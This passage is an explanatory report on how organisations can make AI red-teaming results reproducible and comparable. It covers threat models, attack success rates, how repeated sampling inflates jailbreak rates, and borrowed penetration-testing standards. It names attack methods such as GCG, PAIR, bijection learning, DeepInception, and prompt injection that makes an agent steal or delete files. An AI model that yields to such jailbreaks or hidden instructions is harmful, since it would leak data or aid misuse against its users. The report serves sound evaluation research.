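# Making adversarial testing of AI models reproducible across organizations

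## AI red teaming and the security tests it borrows from

AI red teaming means attacking an AI model, or a product built around one, to find failures before malicious users do. Some organisations call it adversarial testing. A tester may try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or hide an instruction in an email so that an AI assistant with access to the mailbox sends company files to an outsider.

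*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending "red teams" against classified computer systems. AI developers took the term from computer security.

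*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that draws on 26 interviews, describes four steps in a typical exercise. Organisers assemble a group, give it access to the system, ask it to elicit undesirable behaviour, and study the evidence to fix the system and test later ones. Testers elicit the behaviour mostly by prompting. They type a request, read the response and adapt the next request to it. Software can also do this, with one language model writing attacks against another.

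Before the attack starts, the organisers need a threat model, which is a statement of who the attackers are, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University illustrates this with a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried that someone could persuade an employee to open the vault gives its team personnel files and should leave out the lockpicks, which might make the staff suspicious. Either team could do excellent work and discover nothing about the other threat. In an AI exercise, the organisers use the threat model to set attack goals, each a single harmful result that the tester tries to obtain, possibly over many attempts.

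Developers run many of these exercises themselves; Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. They also bring in outsiders. Singh and colleagues describe how OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, and how Anthropic reported later that year on crowdworkers who decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Contractors such as Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also run exercises. In August 2023, members of the public at the hacker conference DEF CON attacked models from eight developers.

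The most basic result of an exercise is a single failure, recorded as a prompt and the response it produced. To summarise many attempts, testers calculate an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge, either a person or a program, counts as achieved. Some teams instead calculate the share of all attacks that succeed, which can give a different figure for the same test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that red teaming used to supply mainly qualitative information, but people now routinely cite success rates as proof that one system is safer than another, often without adequate evidence.

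Someone must then judge how much risk the findings reveal and whether the developer should change the model or hold it back. A low attack success rate is not enough to decide either question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the team had little access or few resources. For the same reason, CSET recommends treating red-team results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, not as an assurance of safety.

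### Scans, penetration tests and red teams on an ordinary network

Security professionals distinguish three kinds of test that outsiders often confuse. The first, a vulnerability scan, is largely automatic. A program identifies the machines on a network and the software they run, then checks them against a database of known weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends scanning as a fast way to measure exposure to individual weaknesses. But scanners raise many false alarms and miss the danger that arises when several minor weaknesses combine.

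A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, usually of agreed scope and length, in which people exploit weaknesses as well as listing them. Wedgbury, Ronto and colleagues (2023) give the example of a tester who finds an open file share, searches it for passwords and uses them to get further into the network. The test shows what the open share can lead to, which a scanner could not show.

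In a red-team exercise, the attackers imitate a realistic adversary and pursue a specific objective rather than trying to find every weakness. BSI's *Enhance your penetration testing regime* (2024) explains that the organisation's own defenders receive no warning because the exercise also tests their ability to notice the attack and respond.

In these terms, much of what AI developers call red teaming is closer to a penetration test of a single component. There is often no team of defenders to surprise, and Singh and colleagues report that practitioners with earlier red-teaming experience object to calling prompting alone red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on red teams in computer security. The AI papers did not report several standard stages of a security engagement, including advance planning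 and vulnerability analysis. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should grow out of the older practice of security red teaming and adopt its procedures. They also present the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that borrowed procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Some of the differences they list do make borrowing harder. Programmers can often fix an ordinary security hole with a small code change, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Testers can also seldom tell why a model failed by examining its internals.

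### Three older remedies

Security testing was inconsistent long before AI red teaming began. Even scanners use different scales. One may grade weaknesses as low, medium or high while another uses five levels, which NIST notes makes their findings difficult to compare. The industry and its regulators tried three remedies.

Written methodologies were meant to keep tests from depending on the habits of whoever ran them. NIST's guide calls for a "repeatable and documented" methodology with at least three phases: planning, execution and analysis. According to the guide, such a methodology makes tests more consistent and structured, helps new staff take over more quickly, and lets organisations reuse people and equipment. NIST also points to the *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, which was already widely used, but it endorses no single method and lets organisations choose the techniques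 that suit them. Two teams could therefore both follow the guide and run quite different tests.

Accreditation addressed the problem that a client who cannot test a network can hardly tell whether a tester has done it well. Under an accreditation scheme, an outside body formally finds that a testing organisation meets set requirements. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs one such scheme, and its *CHECK penetration testing* describes the scheme's purpose as setting standards that government departments and operators of critical infrastructure can trust. CREST, a non-profit membership body, accredits security-testing companies and certifies individual testers. Accreditation does not make the tests themselves uniform. Wedgbury and colleagues, writing with a CREST committee, say that many member companies have adopted a common CREST standard but that methodology still varies between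 vendors.

Financial regulators worried instead that the usual tests were too easy. The Bank of England (2014) launched CBEST in June of that year, after its Financial Policy Committee recommended testing the sector's resilience to cyber-attack. Ian Glover, president of CREST, said in a statement carried by Vigilance Security Magazine that existing penetration tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not address more sophisticated attacks on critical assets. CBEST uses threat-led penetration testing, in which testers attack an institution's live systems by imitating the adversaries judged most likely to target it. Companies that supply the intelligence about those adversaries need accreditation too, which was new for their trade, according to the launch notice on Mondo Visione, a financial news site.

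The European Central Bank (ECB) published a comparable framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. It has since revised the framework to match the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). DORA requires significant institutions to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025).

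### How far AI practice still varies

AI red teaming has no settled equivalent of these arrangements. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that the field had no best practices, and Majumdar and colleagues found no consensus on the scope of an exercise, its structure, or the criteria for assessing it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. It identifies thirteen dimensions on which the instructions to testers differ. Some instructions are a single sentence and others run past five hundred words. One exercise told its testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that nominally test the same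 system for the same kind of harm may give their testers almost entirely different instructions. The review covers only published work, and some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

Feffer and colleagues then measured whether such differences affect results. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. One model used each version to attack five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all, and a single AI judge scored the responses. Against one target, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions covered physical harm in general and 5.1% when they specified loss of life. Across all the targets, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Changing the kind of harm shifted the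 odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model by about 1.31.

These figures call for caution, partly because the worked examples came with particular source texts, and something else in those texts may explain part of their effect. All five targets also came from two model families, so the experiment may understate how much the choice of model matters. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model as attacker and as target. They conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions behind it. Effects of this size could easily create or hide a difference of a few percentage points between two models, but the conclusion is a little strong for very large gaps, since these effects could hardly turn 5% into 90%.

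Instructions are one source of variation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Software also causes variation. In CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources, over half of the tools that could run tests used an AI system to score responses, and the surveyor found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those scores were.

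### Four meanings of a comparable result

Suppose Firm A reports a 4% attack success rate for its model and Firm B reports 20% for a different model. A customer who asks whether the results are comparable could mean any of four things.

If the customer wants proof that a reported failure is real, Firm B has to hand over the prompts, the exact version of the model and its settings so that somebody else can trigger the failure again. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a fair check takes several attempts. Reproducing the failure shows that it exists, but not whether 20% is the right figure.

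A stricter customer may want two teams to get the same number. A result is repeatable if Firm A reruns its test on the same model and again gets about 4%, and reproducible if a different team does so. That team needs the model, the attack goals, the instructions, the number of attempts allowed and the judge. Even if both firms' figures are reproducible, comparing them could be misleading, because Firm A may have given its testers thirty minutes and Firm B two weeks.

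Another question may be whether the two firms tested for the same harms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", meaning the whole range of harm it could do. If Firm A tested for advice on chemical weapons and Firm B for insults, the 16-point gap reflects the difference between the harms more than the difference between the models. A shared list of harms would help, but the results would still differ if chemists worked through it at one firm and crowdworkers at the other. The list could also be incomplete. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current exercises favour risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy, so two firms might use the same list and miss the same dangers.

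Finally, the customer may want to know whether the two reports deserve the same confidence. CSET expresses a similar aim when it wishes people could compare how well different systems were red-teamed. The answer depends on the testers' competence and independence, the records they kept and how often the judge was wrong. The tests need not be identical. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024 edition) calls the scheme "a guiding framework rather than a detailed prescriptive methodology", and each institution faces scenarios drawn from the threats to its own business. A supervisor may trust two such tests equally and still be unable to say which bank is more secure.

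To choose the safer model, the customer needs strictly comparable rates, meaning that the difference between 4% and 20% reflects a difference between the models. Reproducible figures, equal coverage and trustworthy testers help, but the two rates must also estimate the same quantity, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues state in statistical terms. A regulator who only needs to know whether each firm tested its model properly can do without strict comparability.

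## Deciding what two results must have in common

An attack success rate summarises one tester's attempts. If Firm A's model failed on 4 of 100 goals, the 4% accurately describes that test. A customer choosing between the two firms wants to know how well their models will withstand other attackers making other requests, and so treats the 4% as an estimate of something wider. Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated the estimand. Comparing Firm A's 4% with the other firm's 20% makes sense only if the two estimands are comparable.

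Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, illustrate this with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the researchers followed the first group for two years and the second for three, the gap is not evidence that the new treatment works better. Enrolling more patients would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of two-year survival in one group and three-year survival in the other.

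In their framework, three choices determine an attack success rate's estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate. The success criteria define which responses to a request count as undesirable. The distribution of attack goals defines which harmful requests the result covers and how much weight each carries. The conditions of attack cover whatever helps or hinders the attacker, such as knowledge of the system, computing power and the chance to practise on the target. Testers also need a rule for turning attempts into one outcome per goal. They might make a single attempt, or make fifty and count the goal as achieved if any succeeds.

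Let s equal 1 when a response meets the success criteria and 0 when it does not. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is the probability that s = 1 when a tester draws a goal at random from the distribution and attacks the system under the stated conditions. Testers cannot observe this probability directly, so they have to estimate it using a finite list of requests in place of the distribution and a judge's verdicts in place of s.

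A meaningful comparison requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing for the purpose at hand. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, do not meet this requirement. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand, which it will not do if the requests are harmless or the judge is often wrong. Both requirements assume a sensible definition of failure. A tester could define a failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

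Two organisations can meet both requirements without following the same procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers measuring toxic language in Canada would need one definition of toxicity but different materials in English and French. Using an identical procedure also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained the new version of a model on the test questions, even by accident, the old test no longer measures the same thing. Firms A and B therefore need to agree on what they are measuring before they settle on a procedure.

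### One response against 392

The framework's main case study concerns jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of characters to the request and refines that string over 500 steps. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

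They had counted success differently for the two attacks. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses per request at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that letting the judge pick instead made only a modest difference, so the attack effectively succeeded if any of the 392 responses did. GCG had only one response per request.

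A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that one response to a given request counts as a success, and assume that p stays the same and that the responses are independent. One response fails with probability 1 − p. All of K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^K, is about 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would therefore score about 98% under the rule for Generation Exploitation and 1% under the rule for GCG. In the real experiment p varied with the settings, so the formula does not predict the 0.89, but it shows that the extra responses alone could produce a gap of that size. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG generated along the way.

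They also reran the experiment with the same 100 requests, taking 49 responses to each at every setting. With one attempt per request, the success rate on the 13B model stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness). When one success in 49 attempts was enough, the rate climbed steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These shifts roughly cancelled in the average, but a small chance per attempt becomes a large one over 49 attempts. On the smaller 7B version, the one-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings may affect some models even without repeated attempts.

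Their next test used requests from *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. *JailbreakRadar* gave each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once, as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31, but it rose to 0.83 when Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6.

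The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the comparison is rough. The temperature was also 2.0, twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had tried. But Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their model-running software. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. By the strictest of their three evaluation methods, none of the requests succeeded with one response per request, and half succeeded with 100 responses per request.

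Llama 2 dates from 2023, so none of these rates describes a current model, but the flaw in method they show would distort a comparison of new models just as easily. Nguyen and colleagues also show that this flaw can reverse a ranking. They tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another small open model. One rephrases the request in stages, and the other, DeepInception, uses a science-fiction scenario. When the rephrasing attack could draw up to 25 responses per goal and DeepInception only one, rephrasing succeeded on 64% of goals and DeepInception on 32%. When both could draw up to five, rephrasing succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. The change also cut rephrasing from five starting points to one, and the researchers ran each version only once, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

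### Converting a rate to a different number of attempts

Suppose Firm A allowed one attempt per goal and Firm B allowed a hundred. A reader can use the formula to calculate what Firm A's rate would have been with a hundred attempts only if an attempt is equally likely to succeed on every goal.

Take three imaginary systems. System A fails 2% of the time on every goal. System B always fails on 2% of the goals and never fails on the rest. System C fails 1% of the time on every goal.

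| Attempts per goal | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% | 63% |

With one attempt, A and B both fail on 2% of goals. With a hundred, A fails on about 87% and B still fails on 2%. System C looks safer than B in the first row and far more dangerous in the last. Which row matters depends on the threat model. A company that bans a user after one suspicious request should prefer C, while a company whose attackers can automate their requests should prefer B.

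Real systems fall between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give about 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

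NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives a similar example from tests on an older agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. With the same 57% chance on every attempt at every task, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the general pattern. If goal i succeeds with probability p_i on each attempt, the success rate for K attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − p_i)^K across all goals. For any single goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as K grows. The average shrinks much more slowly if a few goals have tiny chances of success, because those goals are likely to keep failing long after the others have succeeded. In jailbreak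 data on 159 requests, improvement was exponential on each request but slower overall for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a faster rise in its overall rate, because every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts.

Two systems with the same average at one number of attempts can therefore have different averages at another, so converting a rate requires data for each goal. With that data, converting to a smaller number of attempts is simple. If c of n attempts on a goal succeeded, the chance that K attempts picked at random from those n include a success is 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Averaging over the goals gives the rate for any K up to n. Firm B could use its records to calculate what its result would have been with one attempt.

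Firm A cannot as easily use its 50 attempts to estimate the success rate after 1,000. If all 50 attempts at a goal fail, the chance of success per attempt might be zero or one in 200, which would lead to very different rates after 1,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of these chances across goals, but the estimate then depends on the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law that earlier researchers had seen in such data, which is another reason to distrust long extrapolations.

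In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from a small test to the much larger number of requests a model receives after release. They measured the probability of a harmful response to each request, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a larger sample. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. This helps a developer decide whether a rare failure will appear after release, but it is not precise enough to establish whether one model is twice as safe as another. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble the later ones.

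All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But a human red teamer learns from each refusal and changes the next request, so the odds shift between attempts, and no formula can predict what the tester would have done with more time. For adaptive attacks, the two firms therefore have to match the effort in advance.

### What else the attacker can do

Test conditions may still differ when the number of attempts is the same, because many automated attacks have their own settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how much these settings change the result. One attack they tested, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a request based on the target's replies. They ran it against Mistral-7B with three instruction templates and one, two or three rounds of rewriting, for nine versions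 in total. The best version succeeded on 69% of 100 requests and the average version on about 40%, while at least one version succeeded on 88%. The spread was wider for bijection learning, in which the attacker teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 versions, the best succeeded on 81% of requests and the average on 16%, and at least one version succeeded on every request.

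Each of these figures is valid for a different kind of attacker. The best rate applies to one who already knows which version works best, the average to one who picks a version at random, and the combined figure to one who tries them all. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three. They take the gap between the best and combined figures as evidence that different versions work on different requests. This is plausible, but the gap could also come from making 36 attempts instead of one. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to run the best version 36 times and compare the result with the combined figure.

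The chance to practise on the target system can affect results even more. Staff at NIST, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed attacks specifically for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, using one random group of tasks to develop the attacks and a separate group to measure them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The separate group was important because a success rate measured on the same goals used to refine an attack shows how well the attack fits those goals, and it may fall on new ones.

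The word "system" can also cover different things. A single prompt-injection rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would mean very little without the environment, safeguards and number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

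Companies make these choices differently. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covers four kinds of environment and gives results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gives one score, for known attacks on the model's connections to outside services. All of these results concern prompt injection, but a customer could not learn which model resists it better by subtracting one company's score from the other's.

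Readers cannot rely on labels to reveal such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu and colleagues used "Top-1" for a rate that counts a goal as achieved if any attack in a set succeeds. The developers of another jailbreak, GPTFuzzer, used the same term for the success rate of the single best attack. Papers often leave the definition unclear and omit the calculation from their published code, so readers may not know which estimand a rate refers to.

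### Whether the goals represent the harm

Two firms could agree on every condition of attack and still get misleading rates if their list of goals is poor. The 160 requests in *JailbreakRadar* cover 16 categories of prohibited use, which Chu and colleagues drew from the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests because these figures were so high, and found that several in the adult-content category were innocuous, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

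They then examined all ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. The request that clearly fell under the ban asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages. Llama 3, whose answers Chu and colleagues had published as examples, refused it.

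Many of the other requests began with "Can you", so a model could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. One asked for help producing a large number of social media posts for a political campaign. Llama 3 asked for more information and wrote no posts. Another asked for campaign emails without saying that the campaign was political, and two of the three examples Llama 3 offered read like messages from a company. A judge that treats every non-refusal as a successful attack would count such answers as safety failures.

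Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as striking given OpenAI's ban. If an attack succeeds on eight of the ten requests, then by the auditors' reading, at least seven of those successes would be responses that do not clearly break the policy.

The audit is limited because it covers one category in detail and relies on the auditors' interpretation of a policy that also forbade "facilitating" political campaigning. A strict reader could count general advice as facilitation and accept all seven borderline requests, which would raise the number of valid requests from one to eight. But the size of that range supports the auditors' larger point, because when a list of requests has no written success criteria, each reader has to decide what the rate measures.

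Giving both models the same flawed list does not cancel the error. A model that answers harmless questions about elections will look more dangerous than one that refuses to discuss politics at all, even if the two are equally unwilling to produce targeted propaganda.

Comparing rates across categories is harder still. If a model fails on 60% of adult-content requests and 20% of hate requests, the first set may simply be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They consider the comparison sound if each set reflects the harmful requests users actually send, because the rates then measure how often the model fails in each area in practice.

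A similar problem arises when goals differ in seriousness. NIST's 57% average covered five tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Adding easy, harmless tasks would raise the average without making the agent more dangerous. NIST recommends reporting the result for each task as well as the average.

Even a well-chosen list supports two different claims. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. It deals with ordinary question-and-answer tests, but the distinction applies equally to attack goals. If System B always fails on the same 2 goals in a list of 100 and never on the others, every repeat of the test will give 2%, and the tester can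 be certain of the rate for that list. But if the 100 goals are a random sample from a much larger population, the rate for that population could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

NIST found that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of goals but not on the wider population of goals. Firm A can show that its model beats Firm B's on a particular list and still lack the evidence to call it safer in general. More attempts on the same goals cannot fully supply that evidence. Firm A needs to test more goals and have some reason to think that they represent the harm in question.

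### When testers are looking for unknown failures

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their requirements to all red teaming. Testers often want to show that a failure is possible or to discover new kinds of failure, and this work does not need to produce a measurement.

Some comparisons are still possible for this kind of work, but counting discoveries is a poor one. If one team reports 30 failures and another 12, the first may have searched for longer or split one weakness into several entries. It is more informative to repeat a successful attack after the developer has issued a fix, or to try it on a different model, and see whether it still works. Replaying attacks is less fair as a way to rank models, because attacks found by searching for weaknesses in Firm A's model will tend to make Firm B's look good, much as older attacks made the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent look good until somebody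 wrote new ones for it. A fair ranking requires a separate search for each model, with similar effort.

Statistics may also help a tester decide whether to keep searching. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session with a system will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have recorded many animals and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species.

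Their method works like a gambler betting repeatedly that this chance is below some value u. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(u − x), where x is 1 if the session revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. The money grows a little after every session without a new failure and shrinks after a session with one. If it grows large enough, that is strong evidence that the chance is below u. Li and colleagues combine many bets of different sizes and starting times to obtain an upper limit on the chance that holds throughout the test with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Testers can check this limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, whereas doing so with an ordinary confidence interval would void its guarantee.

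Lowering the limit takes a lot of testing. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding-agent sessions, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

The method also assumes that sessions are independent draws from the tasks users will bring after release, or from a set with a known relation to those tasks. Red teams rarely meet these assumptions, because red teamers pick a request when the previous one looked promising, and nobody knows how much more or less often a real attacker would send it. The method is therefore better suited to trials with ordinary users than to improvised attacks.

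If two firms used it, they would need the same mix of tasks and the same rule for deciding when a failure is new. A firm that put every data leak in one category would run out of new failures sooner than a firm that distinguished twenty kinds. The firm with the lower limit might also have tested longer, so a limit of 5% for one model and 10% for another does not show that the first has fewer failures left to find.

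## Writing a shared test procedure

Once Firms A and B agree on what to measure, they have to write down what their testers will do. Penetration testers have written such documents for more than two decades, with names such as methodology, guide and standard. Most set out the stages of a test or the contents of its report. Few give binding instructions for the attack itself, so two teams can follow the same document and do very different work.

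Security testers often refer to four guides. The oldest is the *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (OSSTMM), which first appeared in 2000. The non-profit institute ISECOM maintains it, and the current public edition is *OSSTMM 3* (2010). NIST published its guide, SP 800-115, in 2008. A group of security practitioners started work on *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) in 2009. OWASP, a foundation that runs community projects on software security, publishes the *Web Security Testing Guide* for web applications.

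| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| PTES | Seven stages, a written threat model and a report | Tools, techniques and effort |
| OSSTMM | A record of what the team did and did not test, a report form and a scoring formula | Tools, techniques and how much of the manual to follow |
| NIST SP 800-115 | Three phases and a documented method | The choice of method and techniques |
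| OWASP testing guide | A numbered catalogue of tests | Which tests to run and how long to spend on each |

### Stages, scores and checklists

PTES grew out of a discussion among its founders about whether penetration tests had any value. According to the PTES *FAQ*, businesses were getting low-quality work and testers lacked guidance on what a good service required. The group divided a test into seven stages:

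1. Pre-engagement interactions, in which the tester and the client discuss the reasons for the test and agree its scope.
2. Intelligence gathering about the target organisation.
3. Threat modelling, to identify what is worth attacking and who might attack it.
4. Vulnerability analysis, the search for weaknesses.
5. Exploitation, the attempt to break in through them.
6. Post-exploitation, in which the tester finds out what the access is worth and where it leads.
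7. Reporting.

In the third stage of PTES, *Threat Modeling*, testers document their threat model. They deliver it with the final report, and the findings refer back to it. A reader of two reports can then check whether both teams had the same attackers in mind.

The group put its technical guidelines for carrying out a test in a separate guide, not in the standard. The guide names particular tools and explains how to use them. Two teams could therefore complete all seven stages of the standard even if one spent a day trying common passwords and the other spent a month writing a new exploit. The group planned to deal with such differences by defining a minimum for a basic test and several levels of intensity above it. It promised more detail on the levels in version 2.0, which an unofficial copy of the standard still lists as forthcoming.

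ISECOM wanted OSSTMM results to be "consistent and repeatable", but its instructions let testers run the test in their usual way. Testers record their targets, the parts of each target they examined, the protective controls they found and whatever they left out, and they use the test results to fill in a standard report. To get the test certified, they only have to show what they did and did not test, not that they followed the whole manual or any particular section. A reader comparing two such reports can see if one team skipped the wireless network, but the teams may have used quite different techniques on the parts they both covered.

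OSSTMM also has a formula that turns the results into a single score, the "rav". The tester counts the points at which outsiders can interact with the target, then adjusts for protective controls and for flaws. A score of 100 means that the controls exactly balance the exposure. Albrecht and Jensen (2020), in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, argue that this number conveys little about security. ISECOM left risk out of the formula because it considered risk biased and too dependent on circumstances. Albrecht and Jensen reply that nobody can rank two systems without knowing who might attack them. They compare a computer with a flaw that requires physical access to a server that a network of hijacked devices could knock offline. Two testers could agree exactly on the score for each machine and still not know which is more secure.

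They base their case on a close reading of the manual rather than a trial of it, and they accept that its practical steps might still make a usable, if dated, checklist. They also call PTES and OSSTMM incompatible, because PTES gives threat modelling a prominent place and OSSTMM disregards threats. A client who asks for a test "to industry standards" has not said which approach the tester should take. ISECOM is developing a fourth version of OSSTMM.

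NIST gives testers even more freedom, letting them choose their own techniques. Its guide sorts these techniques into three groups: reviewing documents and settings, finding and analysing targets, and confirming suspected weaknesses. The guide includes a template for the rules of engagement, the agreement between tester and client on how the test will run. Organisations may also combine several existing methodologies into one of their own.

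OWASP's testing guide (OWASP, 2020) comes closest to a procedure that two teams could share, because each of its tests has an identifier. For example, WSTG-v42-INFO-02 is the second information-gathering test in version 4.2. The version number matters because a later edition may give the same number to a different test. With these identifiers, two companies can at least establish that they ran the same checks. Version 4.2 came out in December 2020 and is still the stable version while OWASP works on version 5.0.

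A fixed list can lead testers to miss attacks. Albrecht and Jensen give the example of a methodology that does not cover IPv6, the newer addressing system for the internet. Testers who keep to that methodology will miss every attack that uses IPv6. Two teams are also more likely to overlook the same things the more closely they follow the same list.

### What testing companies did with the documents

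The most detailed evidence on how testers use these documents comes from *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016). The researchers, from Lancaster University and BSI, the UK's national standards body, interviewed 54 people, mostly in the UK: 32 from companies that sell tests, 15 from client organisations and 9 from coordinating bodies such as CREST. Two people were counted in more than one group.

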